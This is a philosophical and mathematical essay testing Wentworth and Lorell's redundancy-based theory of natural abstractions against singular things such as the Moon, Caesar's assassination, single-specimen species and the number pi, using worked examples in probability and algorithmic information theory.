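# Unique objects, one-off events and rare kinds as tests of redundancy-based abstraction

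## The redundancy criterion and the problem of singular things

An abstraction describes part of the world by throwing away most of the detail and keeping a small summary that is still good for prediction. "Pencil" and "temperature" are both abstractions. Most ways of throwing away detail would leave a useless summary, so a theory of concepts has to explain what makes some summaries useful. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, has proposed an answer based on redundant information and has developed its mathematics with David Lorell. The central claim, the redundancy criterion, is that good abstractions are, or are functions of, information that one could recover from many different parts of a system.

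The redundancy criterion fits kinds with many members well. Two people who have met entirely different dogs will still have learned much the same things about dogs in general. But people also have concepts of singular things, which are particular objects, people and events, such as the Moon, a grandmother or the fall of the Berlin Wall. There is only one of each, so it isn't obvious what the information would be redundant across. Rare kinds, which have few known members or only one, raise a similar difficulty.

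### Pencils and gears

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* (Wentworth, 2022) starts from two examples, the first of which is the pencil. Someone who doesn't know that pencils usually have a graphite core inside wood could learn it from any of the world's many pencils, and could then use it to predict what any of the others is made of.

The second example is a single gear spinning in a gearbox. A patch of its surface a few nanometres across contains perhaps a hundred atoms, and averaging their rotational velocities about the gear's centre gives a reasonably precise estimate of how fast the whole gear is turning. Any other patch would give about the same estimate, and anyone who knows the gear's speed can predict the average motion of every patch. The rest of the atoms' motion is local vibration, which gives practically no information about the vibration in a distant patch.

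In the pencil example, the information is spread across many instances of a kind, while in the gear example it is spread across patches of one object. The gear argument would be the same if no other gear had ever existed, so even the early form of the criterion did not require multiple instances of a kind.

The same post contains an even simpler case, with one coin toss and one slip of paper on which somebody has written "H" or "T". Wentworth tests for redundancy by resampling, which means repeatedly discarding the value of one variable and drawing a new one using only what the other variables imply. If the record is reliable, the slip restores the coin's result each time and the coin restores the slip's, so the information survives indefinitely. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each step has roughly a 20% chance of losing the original result, and after a hundred steps almost no information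 about it remains. The toss is a one-off event, and its result is redundant because of a record outside it.

In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth also applies the idea to one particular water bottle. The bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but around six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. He describes such abstractions as localised. For example, information about a gear's rotation is present throughout the gear but mostly not beyond its edge.

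These examples support only limited conclusions about concepts of particular things. For pencils, redundancy yields what pencils are like in general, which is plausibly most of the concept of a pencil. For the gear, it yields a speed, which is a fact about the gear at a certain moment. Getting from facts like that to a concept of this gear as a particular thing takes some further argument.

### The two conditions

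The later mathematics replaces resampling with two conditions that are easier to check. They apply to a system divided into variables X1, ..., Xn, each called a part. A part may be a piece of matter, a moment, a record or a whole instance of a kind. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, but their proofs do not require this.

The entropy H(X) measures uncertainty about X in bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. The mutual information between X and Y, H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. All of these quantities require a probability distribution over the parts, and where that distribution comes from when there is only one gear is a separate question.

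A latent, written Λ, is a variable that is not directly observed but is included in a model to explain how the parts are related. For example, if the parts are rolls of a die, the die's bias is a latent.

The mediation condition says that the parts are approximately independent of one another given Λ. In the exact case,

P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × ... × P(Xn | Λ).

Someone who already knows the bias of a die learns nothing about the next roll from the last one. The latent has to account for all the information the parts share.

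The redundancy condition comes in two strengths. In the strong form, any one part is enough to estimate the latent:

H(Λ | Xi) ≈ 0 for every part Xi.

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a photograph of a bicycle, where any small patch of the bicycle in the image gives away its colour. The weak form, which appears in Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 draft of the same paper, says only that dropping any one part loses no information about the latent:

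P(Λ | all parts) = P(Λ | all parts except Xi) for every part Xi.

The difference matters for kinds. A single dog may have three legs, so one animal is not a reliable guide to the normal number, but leaving one dog out of a thousand doesn't change the answer. One roll of the die likewise gives very little information about its bias, while any 999 out of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate as all of them. Using bigger parts, such as the first 500 rolls and the second 500, can restore the strong form. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this because the error bounds they can prove get worse as the number of parts grows.

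A natural latent is a latent that meets both the mediation and redundancy conditions, at least approximately. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is the textbook case. A thermometer in any sizeable chunk of the gas gives the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk doesn't help predict the detailed state of another some distance away.

### Why it takes both conditions

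An art project shows how the conditions work together. Alice draws random purple and green lines on a sheet of paper. She makes a copy, erases its purple lines and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The two pictures share only the green lines, so someone who has seen Alice's picture and wants to predict Bob's need only remember those.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the green lines carry 10 bits of information and each set of purple lines carries 20. Here are four candidates for a latent:

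| Candidate latent | Uncertainty about it given Alice's picture | Uncertainty about it given Bob's picture | Information the pictures still share given the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 0 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Half of the green lines | 0 bits | 0 bits | 5 bits |
| All of the green lines | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The whole of Alice's picture | 0 bits | 20 bits | 0 bits |

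Redundancy requires zeros in the two middle columns. It excludes Alice's whole picture, because nobody can work out her purple lines from Bob's sheet. Mediation requires a zero in the last column, and it excludes the candidates that leave out some of the green lines. Mediation therefore guarantees that a latent contains all of the shared information, and redundancy guarantees that it contains nothing else. Only the green lines satisfy both conditions.

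Wentworth and Lorell prove in general that if one latent meets the mediation condition and another meets the redundancy condition over the same parts, the mediating latent determines the redundant one. The reason is fairly intuitive with two parts. Each part alone fixes the redundant latent, so its value is something the parts share, and the mediator accounts for everything they share. A natural latent is therefore the smallest possible mediator and the largest possible piece of redundant information, and any two natural latents over the same parts contain the same information.

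The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met, which is important because exact cases are rare. In the worked example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was in the majority, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

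### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's interest in this comes from a broader conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he makes roughly three claims: for most systems, the information relevant far from a system is much smaller than the system itself; these small summaries are the objects and concepts that people ordinarily use; and a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. If the hypothesis is true, people could hope to find familiar concepts inside an AI system.

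Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, point out that this combines two claims. The Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is that functions of redundant or conserved information describe those abstractions well. Either could be true without the other. For example, different minds might converge on the same concepts because they have similar needs, rather than because of redundancy.

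They also note that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information under the second claim, but not every such function is a natural abstraction. For example, a gear's rotation speed and temperature are both redundant across its patches, so any weighted sum of the two is also redundant, but nobody has a concept of that sum.

Singular things seem to challenge mainly the Redundant Information Hypothesis. Convergence on a concept of the Moon isn't especially puzzling, since anyone on Earth with working eyes has the chance to form it. Chan, Lang and Jenner already allow that a person who has never seen snow will lack the concept and will pick it up quickly on meeting some. The same would apply to a concept of somebody's grandmother, which only people who have met or heard of her will have. It remains open whether redundancy explains why those people have it.

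A defender could treat singular things as a few harmless exceptions, but this doesn't look very promising. In the AXRP interview Wentworth does say that the hypothesis is compatible with some human concepts missing the natural boundaries, and that the current framework cannot handle mathematical concepts such as "group". But according to him, the sign of a badly fitting concept is that people who use the word keep getting confused because no two of them mean quite the same thing by it. People who talk about the Moon have no such trouble. Concepts of individuals are also among the most common that anyone has, so a theory that set them aside would leave out much of its subject.

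### When one mind's concept must be a function of another's

The 2025 paper gives the strongest argument linking the two hypotheses. Suppose now that Alice and Bob are two observers, each with a model of the same environment. Their models make the same predictions about two parts of it, X1 and X2, but may use quite different latents. Each latent meets the mediation condition, meaning that it accounts for everything X1 and X2 have in common. When can Alice be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that the value of hers can be worked out from the value of his, whatever latent he uses?

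Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice can be sure if, and only if, her latent is a natural latent. The "if" follows from the earlier theorem that mediators determine redundant latents, since her latent is redundant and Bob's mediates. For the "only if", Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, because X1 trivially accounts for whatever X1 and X2 share, and he could equally use X2. A guarantee that covers every choice Bob could make has to cover these two, so Alice's latent must be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the strong redundancy condition.

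This would explain how strangers can mean the same thing by a word, provided that the assumptions hold. The theorem applies only if Bob's latent captures everything the parts share. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts, and for an object like the Moon the result depends heavily on the division. A natural latent also doesn't always exist. In the exact case with two parts, it exists only if some quantity can be calculated with certainty from either part and the parts are independent given that quantity. Many systems have only the empty latent, or no natural latent at all.

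### Three hard cases

Applying any of this to a singular thing requires specifying X1, ..., Xn. This is less straightforward than it sounds, even for pencils. A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post, crediting the thought to Erik Jenner, asked where the variables come from, given that each one is already a whole pencil. For singular things, the obvious choice of parts tends to be wrong.

If the parts are instances, then for the Moon they will be the moons of Earth, Jupiter, Saturn and so on. These share the general character of moons, and a person could know all of it without ever having heard of the Moon. So the parts have to be something other than instances. They could be pieces of the Moon's rock, as with the gear, or time-slices, meaning the states of the Moon at different moments. They could also be records, meaning things outside the Moon that carry information about it, such as the light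 it scatters or a photograph. These choices don't all pick out the same information.

The assassination of Julius Caesar is a harder case. A group of senators stabbed him to death in Rome in 44 BC, and the event was soon over, so nobody can inspect a further time-slice of it. Treating other assassinations as the parts would yield the general concept of an assassination rather than the concept of this one. One might divide the event into the separate attackers and blows, but people who know almost nothing about those details still have a concept of the event. They do have records, which makes the case resemble the coin and the slip of paper on a larger scale. It is less tidy, though, because many accounts of Caesar's death draw on earlier accounts, whereas the person who wrote the slip looked at the coin.

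The last case is a species that biologists know from a single specimen. Instances do seem to be the right kind of part here, since the concept is of a kind, but with only one instance the conditions no longer single out a latent. Every latent satisfies mediation, even an empty one, because there is no second part for the specimen to share anything with. Anything that can be calculated from the specimen satisfies strong redundancy, down to a scratch on its shell. The empty latent and a complete description of the animal would therefore both count as natural latents, and the theorem that made the green lines the unique answer no longer applies, because it needs at least two parts. Weak redundancy has the opposite problem. Leaving out the only part leaves nothing to estimate from, so the condition rules out everything that biologists could learn from the specimen.

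A biologist could look inside the specimen instead. Its cells carry nearly the same genome, so redundancy across pieces of the animal is easy to find. But that describes only one animal, and the biologist wants to know which of its features the rest of the species shares. Other members of the species would show this directly, but nobody has found any.

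## What it means for a single thing to carry shared information

The calculations for the gear, the coin and Alice's picture all started from a probability distribution. For a thing that exists only once, it isn't obvious what such a distribution could describe. This suggests an argument that the redundancy criterion does not apply to singular things at all:

1. Mutual information between two parts requires a probability distribution over their possible states.
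2. A probability distribution describes how often each state occurs in some population.
3. A unique thing does not belong to a population of the right sort.
4. So there is no such thing as the mutual information between the parts of a unique thing, and the criterion has nothing to work on.

Wentworth had asked what information is redundant across the genomes of two random humans. A commenter on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* objected that a single human has one genome and not a distribution, and asked whether Wentworth meant that an observer starts out unsure how common different genomes are and learns this from examples.

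The third premise is hard to deny for the Moon, since we can only learn from the population of moons what moons are like in general. One could instead reject the second premise by taking the probabilities to describe someone's uncertainty, or the ways the thing could physically have been different. Or one could reject the first and measure shared information without probabilities.

### Uncertainty before looking

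People can be uncertain about a single thing without having a population of such things. Suppose a geneticist is about to read one position on one man's Y chromosome, first in a skin cell and then in a blood cell. She thinks the letter is equally likely to be A or G, and she is sure that the two cells will match. Before she reads the skin cell, she has 1 bit of uncertainty about the blood cell, and afterwards she has none, so the cells have 1 bit of mutual information. If she expects nothing else to connect them, the letter is a natural latent over the two cells.

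This seems to be how Wentworth and Lorell intend their probabilities. Their 2025 theorem is about Bayesian agents, whose probabilities express degrees of belief. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an introduction to their approach, points out that even one particular ball is a latent on this view, because a person receives only visual and tactile data and infers "this specific ball" from it. So a particular ball is as good a candidate for a latent as balls in general.

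Other cases still matter, because we base our beliefs about a single thing on them. The geneticist's even odds are probably based on other men's chromosomes, and her confidence that the cells will match is based on other people's cells. But she doesn't need other instances of this man. Similarly, nobody has seen a second Moon, but anyone who has handled stones would expect the pieces of the Moon to move together.

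A drawback of this answer is that shared information depends on the observer. A second geneticist who is 90% confident of an A would calculate about 0.47 bits for the same two cells, and a third who has already seen the man's results would calculate 0 bits. Another commenter on the 2022 post raised this objection to resampling, arguing that there is probably no actual randomness in the universe, so resampling has to rely on somebody's prior beliefs. The resulting abstractions would depend on the observer too, which seems to undermine the hope that they are natural.

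The chromosome example suggests that the objection, though it has some force, proves less than it seems to. The first two geneticists disagree about the amount of shared information, but they have the same latent because they agree that the cells match and that nothing else connects them. They would need different latents only if they disagreed about how the cells are related. If one of them suspected that both cells had also inherited a mutation from the same embryonic cell, the letter would no longer account for everything she thought the cells shared, and her latent would have to include the mutation.

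Wentworth and Lorell assume more agreement than this, since their theorem applies to agents who already make the same predictions about the parts. Seeing many pencils or dogs could bring two people's predictions together, but for a unique thing, agreement has to come from shared background knowledge or from repeated observation of that thing.

Wentworth came closest to replying on the 2022 post when he answered someone else, who had proposed defining abstractions as ingredients in the models that agents build. He said that all his work took place in a "God's eye" model. He expected that an agent inside that model could usefully measure only its natural abstractions, and he planned to return to the agent's perspective once the mathematics of the God's-eye version was as clean as possible.

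This doesn't fully answer the objection about observers. Fixing one distribution is reasonable for doing the mathematics, and the abstractions then don't vary between agents inside the model. But an observer who knew everything would give the actual state of the world a probability of 1, and every entropy would be zero. The God's-eye model therefore has to leave some things uncertain, and Wentworth doesn't explain in his reply what determines which ones.

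### Ways the thing could have been

Physics might determine the distribution, which would then range over the states that the thing could physically have been in, regardless of what anyone believes about them.

In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked how probabilities could arise in a deterministic world. Wentworth answered with the example of a billiard table on which the balls never lose energy. Each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's angle, so small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose one person knows the balls' positions to the nearest micrometre and another to the nearest nanometre. If position errors also double at each collision, ten collisions multiply them by 1,024, so the second person then knows the positions only about as well as the first did at the start. After about thirty collisions, both have errors of a metre or more and neither has any idea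 where the balls are.

The two people start with different uncertainties but end up in nearly the same position because of how billiard balls behave, not because of anyone's opinions. The total energy, however, stays the same through every collision, so early and late states of the table share it. To this extent, physics determines what is redundant.

The probabilities still belong to an observer, though. When Filan pressed him on why anyone would be uncertain in the first place, Wentworth said that many different states of the table lead to the same observation. For example, a person with a ruler can't see whether a ball is a nanometre to one side. He added that one could measure how much Filan knows about the balls by comparing Filan's guesses with someone else's nanometre-precise readings. The observer's ignorance therefore has physical causes and can be measured.

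A more serious difficulty is that chaos explains only uncertainty about the details. A latent carries information only if it could have had another value. The gear's could have, since somebody could have run the motor faster. For the Moon, it is much less clear which alternatives to consider. One could vary its position in its orbit, its pattern of craters, or its whole history back to the collision that probably formed it. Anything that stays fixed across the chosen range has zero entropy and so isn't part of the latent. If the Moon is rocky in every alternative, for example, the fact that it is rocky carries no information. It's also unclear when the alternatives stop being different states of the Moon and become different moons. The physical reading works well once somebody has specified a range of alternatives, but specifying it is a lot like choosing a population.

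### Shared information without probabilities

Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed in the 1960s, avoids the first premise. *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings* (2025) says the crucial difference from the usual theory is that the algorithmic theory concerns the best compression of one specific object, rather than the average compression over a distribution.

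The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both x and y. The algorithmic mutual information between them is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

This is the number of bits saved by describing the two strings together.

Suppose two observatories each photograph the full Moon, and the shortest description of each photograph takes 8 million bits. In each description, 5 million bits describe the markings on the Moon's face and 3 million describe noise from the camera and the air. A joint description needs to describe the markings only once, so it takes 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 million bits. The photographs therefore share 8 + 8 − 11 = 5 million bits, and this calculation doesn't require imagining a population of Moons.

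*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) uses this quantity to infer causal connections between single objects. In one example, a reader of two similar texts suspects that one author copied from the other or that both copied from a third. The similarities support this suspicion only if they are not so obvious that two people could have come up with them separately. Five million bits of lunar markings would easily meet this condition.

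Wentworth and Lorell applied natural latents to this setting in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that looks for the shortest programs that reproduce its data. In the story, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those", and the puzzle is why the bartender brings the right thing. Each drink is a string, and a latent is another string that helps generate them. The mediation condition now requires the latent and some extra bits for each drink to give a nearly shortest description of all the drinks together. The redundancy condition requires the latent and one drink's extra bits to give a nearly shortest description of that drink alone.

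The two photographs of the Moon can take the place of the drinks. The lengths below are in millions of bits:

| Candidate latent | Describing both photographs | Describing the second photograph alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 16 | 8 |
| The Moon's markings | 11 | 8 |
| The whole first photograph | 11 | 11 |
| *Shortest possible description* | *11* | *8* |

Only the markings have the shortest possible length in both columns. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two strings meet the conditions, a short program can compute either one from the other. So two observers who looked for such a latent in the photographs would find essentially the same thing.

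They do not show that a latent of this kind usually exists. A reviewer of the post noted that it has no rigorous example and suggested one in which a single fixed program turns long random strings into data, so the program is probably the natural latent. How closely real photographs resemble this example is an open question.

Two more recent lines of work also define concepts without a population. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, represents an agent's whole experience as one string and defines concepts as pieces of information that are each recoverable from the others, so a single life provides enough data for concepts. But pieces can meet this condition without being redundant. Take two random strings, and a third that marks the places where they differ. Any two of these determine the remaining one, yet no two share any information. Hu has a separate measure, excess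 information, for the extra bits that such a split requires. It is large here, because describing the three strings separately takes 50% more bits than describing them together.

The other line comes from Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which allows a separate latent for every group of observations that have something in common. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, published in March 2026, proves that any natural latent can be used to build a condensation, and any good enough condensation to build a weak natural latent. Those proofs still use probability distributions. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* uses programs instead, with the example of a single image of two red squares on a black background. Ideally, the program would have one component for "red square" in general and another for each particular square. This is encouraging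 because the individual squares would get their own components from just one picture.

The same post describes a flaw in its own approach. For a long random string in which 70% of the bits are 1s, ideally one component would record the 70% and a small component would record each bit. But a separate component can't be shorter than 1 bit, while the best compression uses only about 0.88 bits per observation. The post suggests a repair, credited to Eisenstat, in which the main component generates a probability distribution over the others. This brings probabilities back, although they are now part of a program and don't describe a population.

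One of the algorithmic reading's more general limits is that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Finding a short program that outputs a photograph shows that K is no larger than the program's length, but in general nobody can prove that no shorter program exists. Since the formula subtracts one such estimate from the sum of two others, an estimate of the shared information could be too high or too low. In practice, it could be far too low. If one observatory encrypted its photograph with a 256-bit key, the two files would still share almost 5 million bits, because a program containing the key could decrypt the photograph, but no feasible compression software would find the connection.

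The second limit is that the quantities are exact only up to small terms. Switching programming languages can change K(x) by a constant, and many of the theorems add errors that grow with the logarithm of the complexity. These errors hardly matter for 5 million bits, but they matter a lot for the coin toss and the slip of paper from the previous section, which share 1 bit on the probabilistic reading. The algorithmic reading is too imprecise to measure that bit.

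The algorithmic reading still depends partly on prior beliefs. Hu sets out a standard result, the coding theorem, which gives each string a weight based on the programs that output it, with shorter programs counting for more. K(x) is the negative logarithm of that weight, to within a constant. In effect, the algorithmic reading assumes a standard observer who favours short programs. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) notes that, on average, algorithmic quantities typically match the probabilistic ones. Background knowledge also matters, because Wentworth and Lorell let their inductors consult a database of everything they already know. They give this as the main reason to expect simple latents in a complicated world. If the database contained a detailed map of the Moon, though, the two photographs would share almost no information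 beyond the map.

### Observers who already know

The same thing happens with ordinary probabilities. The mediation condition guarantees that an astronomer who knows the Moon's face by heart can't use one photograph of it to improve her prediction of another. If the criterion used her current beliefs, the natural latent over the photographs would be empty, which would imply that she lost the concept of the Moon by learning its face so well.

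This problem also affects kinds. Although any two people have nearly identical genomes, a geneticist who already knew the exact frequency of every variant would learn nothing about one random person's genome from that of another, unrelated person. She would already know the parts that all humans share, and the rest would be independent draws. So the answer to the commenter's question about genomes is yes, Wentworth's example does need an observer who is still unsure about the frequencies.

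The concept therefore has to come from the prior model, which describes the parts before anyone has learned the latent's value. The latent is a variable in that model, and the astronomer still has that variable after learning its value. Resampling already works this way, because it never uses direct knowledge of the latent.

The prior model is harder to specify for a singular thing than for a quantity like temperature. People often come across gases whose temperature they don't know, so they keep using a model in which the temperature is uncertain, but the astronomer won't come across another Moon. Her prior could be what she would believe if she forgot everything about the Moon, but deciding which beliefs to remove already requires a concept of it. It might be better to use the beliefs of a newcomer who hasn't seen the Moon. This fits the theory's focus on communication, but it makes the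 astronomer's concept of the Moon depend on what someone else doesn't know.

### The number pi

Mathematical objects are an even harder case. Pi could not have had any other value, and a variable with only one possible value has zero entropy. Pi therefore meets the redundancy condition trivially, whatever the parts are, because there is no uncertainty about it to remove. The same is true of the number 2, so as latents, both are indistinguishable from the empty latent, which carries no information.

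This is awkward because pi fits the informal idea behind the criterion very well. Someone who has never heard of pi could estimate it by measuring a wheel, a plate or a tree trunk, and then use it to predict the circumference of any other circle from its diameter.

None of the three readings fits pi easily. The physical reading fails because pi could not have been different. The algorithmic reading gives pi very little information. Two books that each list its first million digits agree on every digit, but a short program can print them all, so the books share only about as many bits as that program contains. The uncertainty reading seems more promising because most people don't know the millionth digit, but standard probability theory gives a probability of 1 to anything that follows from the axioms, even for people who haven't done the calculation. The 2022 post lists logical uncertainty,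 which is uncertainty about what follows from the axioms, among the extensions that its mathematics still needs.

Finzi and colleagues (2026) argue that Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories both have trouble with what people can learn from data, partly because both assume observers with unlimited computing power. This diagnosis seems to fit. A deterministic calculation, such as computing the digits of pi, never produces new information for such an observer, but it can for anyone with limited computing power.

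Wentworth accepts that his framework can't yet handle groups. In a reply on the 2022 post, he said he expected it would eventually have to go beyond mutual information. He guessed that most of its structure would carry over to category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them, but said he lacked the expertise to do this himself. An extension that handled groups might still not cover pi. A group is a kind of structure with many instances, so information can at least be redundant across them. Pi has no other instances, and a reasoner who can calculate without limit is never uncertain about its value.

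## One object: redundancy across its parts, over time and across records

Ordinary objects don't have pi's difficulty. A chair could have stood somewhere else or had longer legs, and somebody who hasn't seen it will be unsure of its position and leg length. But applying the redundancy criterion still requires dividing the chair into parts, and which information is redundant depends on how it is divided.

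### The two latents of a chair

Wentworth and Lorell consider a wooden chair. Its pieces move together, so anyone who knows its shape can look at one leg and work out roughly where the seat and the back are. The small vibrations that remain are roughly independent between pieces far apart. The chair's position and orientation are therefore a natural latent over its pieces at one moment.

The chair's shape is a natural latent over time-slices. Seeing the whole chair on any one day is enough to learn its shape. People push chairs around, so once the shape is known, seeing where the pieces were in January helps little in predicting where they will be in June.

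Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these two latents are, in some sense, what make it coherent to treat the chair as a single rigid object. If either fails, treating the chair that way becomes less useful. They also describe a gas gaining such latents when it freezes. Distant chunks of the gas share a temperature and a pressure but have no lasting arrangement. Once the gas is solid, its chunks have a common position and orientation, and their arrangement persists.

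The example assumes some background knowledge. The pieces of a chair usually have similar temperatures, for instance, so the chair's position and orientation account for everything the pieces share only if the observer already knows the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell allow a latent to be natural given such background information.

The first latent, the chair's position, also relies on the second, its shape. If the parts are as small as possible, each being one piece of the chair at one moment, neither latent is redundant over them. A newcomer who sees only a leg on Monday can't tell what shape the chair is, and without the shape he can't tell where the back is. He has to learn the shape from a whole time-slice before he can work out the chair's position from any one piece.

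### Dividing up the Moon

The Moon is also a rigid object, to a good approximation, but it is less obvious which facts about it are redundant. A single crater makes a good test. Tycho, in the Moon's southern highlands, is about 85 km across and probably a little over 100 million years old. Whether it belongs to the shared information depends on what the parts are:

| Parts | What the parts share | Does this include Tycho? |
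|---|---|---|
| Chunks of rock at one moment | The Moon's position, orientation and motion, for someone who knows its shape | No |
| Time-slices from the past thousand years | Its shape, surface, mass and orbit | Yes |
| Sharp photographs of the full Moon from Earth | The markings on its near side | Yes |
| Tide measurements | The strength of its pull and its changing position | No |

If we cut the Moon into a million equal chunks, each about 28 km on a side, only around a dozen would touch the crater Tycho. Some debris from the impact lies much farther away, but a typical chunk from deep inside the Moon contains no evidence of the crater. The strong redundancy condition therefore excludes Tycho.

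Whether the crater passes the weak condition depends on how finely we cut the Moon. Leaving out any one of these dozen chunks loses almost no information, because the others still show that the crater is there. But if we cut the Moon into only a thousand chunks, Tycho might fall entirely inside one of them, and leaving out that chunk would lose most of the information.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that for most everyday concepts the strong condition is too strict and the weak one too lenient. They have considered an intermediate condition, which would require most random samples of perhaps 2% of the parts to reveal the latent. Tycho would fail this condition because roughly three-quarters of such samples from the million chunks would miss it altogether. But they haven't found a version that works in general, because someone could encode information so that any 2% of the parts reveal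 it while smaller samples reveal nothing.

The crater is much more likely to meet the strong condition across time-slices. Tycho has been there for all of human history, so every slice from that period includes it. But the Moon is about 4.5 billion years old, and Tycho has existed for only around 2% of that time, so the crater would fail again if the slices came from the Moon's whole history.

The relevant result in the 2025 paper concerns systems that change in random steps. If part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over a given number of steps while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled, Wentworth and Lorell expect the unchanged part to be a natural latent between the first state and the last. Over a thousand years, that part includes Tycho, but over four billion it doesn't. Chan, Lang and Jenner make a similar point about distance. A gear's speed matters to someone a few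 feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy. They therefore doubt that theorems about infinite distances describe most abstractions people use.

The Moon's time-slices also share an orbit, which the chair's don't. *Redundant Records of the Past* (Strasberg, 2026), a paper on how quantum systems leave records, discusses Einstein's question of whether the Moon is there when nobody looks. The Moon's surroundings redundantly record its position at each time, but these positions are far from independent. Its position and velocity at one moment are enough to calculate its earlier and later positions using Newton's laws. Mediation therefore requires the latent over its time-slices to include its orbit, and where it is in that orbit, as well as its shape. This seems like a good result for the theory, since the Moon's regular path across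 the sky is a large part of what most people know about it.

Records differ more from one another than chunks or time-slices do. A tide gauge responds to the Moon's gravity and would give practically the same readings if the crater Tycho had never formed. A photograph shows Tycho but is poor evidence of the Moon's mass. If the parts include records of every type, they have little more in common than information about roughly where the Moon was. The surface markings become redundant only if we restrict the parts to images that are detailed enough, and the criterion includes no such restriction.

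Records also always concern the past, as Strasberg emphasises. Even someone looking at the Moon sees it as it was about 1.3 seconds earlier. This hardly matters for an object that lasts, but it matters for events, which may be over before anyone examines their traces.

### Measuring one stick many times

An example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* helps to show how many records a single object needs. Someone measures a stick n times, and nobody has useful information about its length beforehand. Each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

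The resampling test now alternates between two steps. The first step discards the length and draws a new one using only the measurements. Their average determines the length to within about σ/√n, so the new length differs from the average by about that much. The second step discards all the measurements and draws new ones around the new length. Their average typically differs from the new length by another σ/√n.

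The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ²/n per round. After T rounds, the estimate has typically drifted by

σ√(2T/n).

Suppose σ is 1 cm and the test runs for 100 rounds. With 10,000 measurements, the drift is 0.14 cm, so the original length is almost perfectly preserved. With ten measurements, the drift is 4.5 cm, which is much larger than the error in a single measurement.

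The formula doesn't give a fixed number of records at which the length becomes redundant, because the number of measurements needed to preserve the information grows without limit as the number of rounds increases. In practice, Wentworth treats the length as approximately conserved when n is large.

This test seems too strict for an object with few records. Ten measurements give the length to within about 0.3 cm, which is good enough for most purposes, and that information disappears only because the procedure keeps replacing the measurements with copies of copies. The later conditions handle this case better. If we divide the ten measurements into two batches of five, each batch gives the length to within about 0.45 cm, so a rough value for the length is approximately a natural latent over the two batches. With two batches of 5,000, the error falls to 0.014 cm. Under these conditions, even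 a few records share some information about the length, and more records make that information more precise.

All of this assumes that the errors are independent. If every measurement came from the same faulty ruler, the measurements would agree on the wrong length, and taking more wouldn't help. Similarly, more photographs of the Moon from Earth wouldn't show most of its far side, because the Moon keeps nearly the same face towards us. Nobody saw that part until a Soviet probe photographed it in 1959, but people already thought of the Moon as a solid body with a far side. They must have got this from their general knowledge of solid objects, since it wasn't redundant across their views of the Moon.

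Quantum physics suggests that records of everyday objects are extremely plentiful. Wojciech Zurek's framework, quantum Darwinism, attributes the agreement between observers to the many copies of information that an object leaves in its surroundings. Zurek notes in *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022) that our eyes catch only a tiny fraction of the light an object scatters, so that fraction has to carry enough information by itself. In *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment* (2010), Riedel and Zurek modelled a tiny sphere that could be in either of two places, which is 1 bit of information, and counted how many separate groups of photons each supplied nearly all of that bit. They estimate that one microsecond of sunlight imprints the location of a dust grain one micrometre across about 100 million times, and that the number of copies grows in proportion to the time. Perfectly uniform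 light from every direction would produce no redundant copies, because the photons' directions would already be completely random. The estimate is probably rough, since the calculation assumes an object much smaller than the wavelength of the light, and the grain is not. Strasberg adds that in such calculations the information is in the phase of the light, which human eyes can't detect at this scale. For objects at least as wide as a hair, ordinary optics applies and we can see where they are.

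These copies mostly concern where an object is at a given moment. A different grain of the same size and material, in the same place, would have scattered the light the same way.

### Whether the latents add up to one concept

The Moon therefore has one latent over its chunks, another over its time-slices and at least one over its records. People seem to have a single concept of the Moon, so the theory needs some way to combine these latents.

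The latents fit together in a single model, which is one reason for optimism. It contains a lasting shape and surface, and a position and orientation that change over time. The shape and position predict where each chunk is. With the direction of the sunlight, they also predict what a photograph will show. Information from one set of parts also helps with the others. For example, an astronaut who had studied photographs of the Moon could recognise a crater rim in front of her and work out where she was standing.

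However, the uniqueness theorem for natural latents only compares latents over the same parts. Two observers who both use time-slices will find the same latent, but the theorem doesn't link it to the latent over the chunks. To make that link, they need to know that the chunks and the slices come from the same object. This looks circular, because the object's boundary is one of the things the theory should explain.

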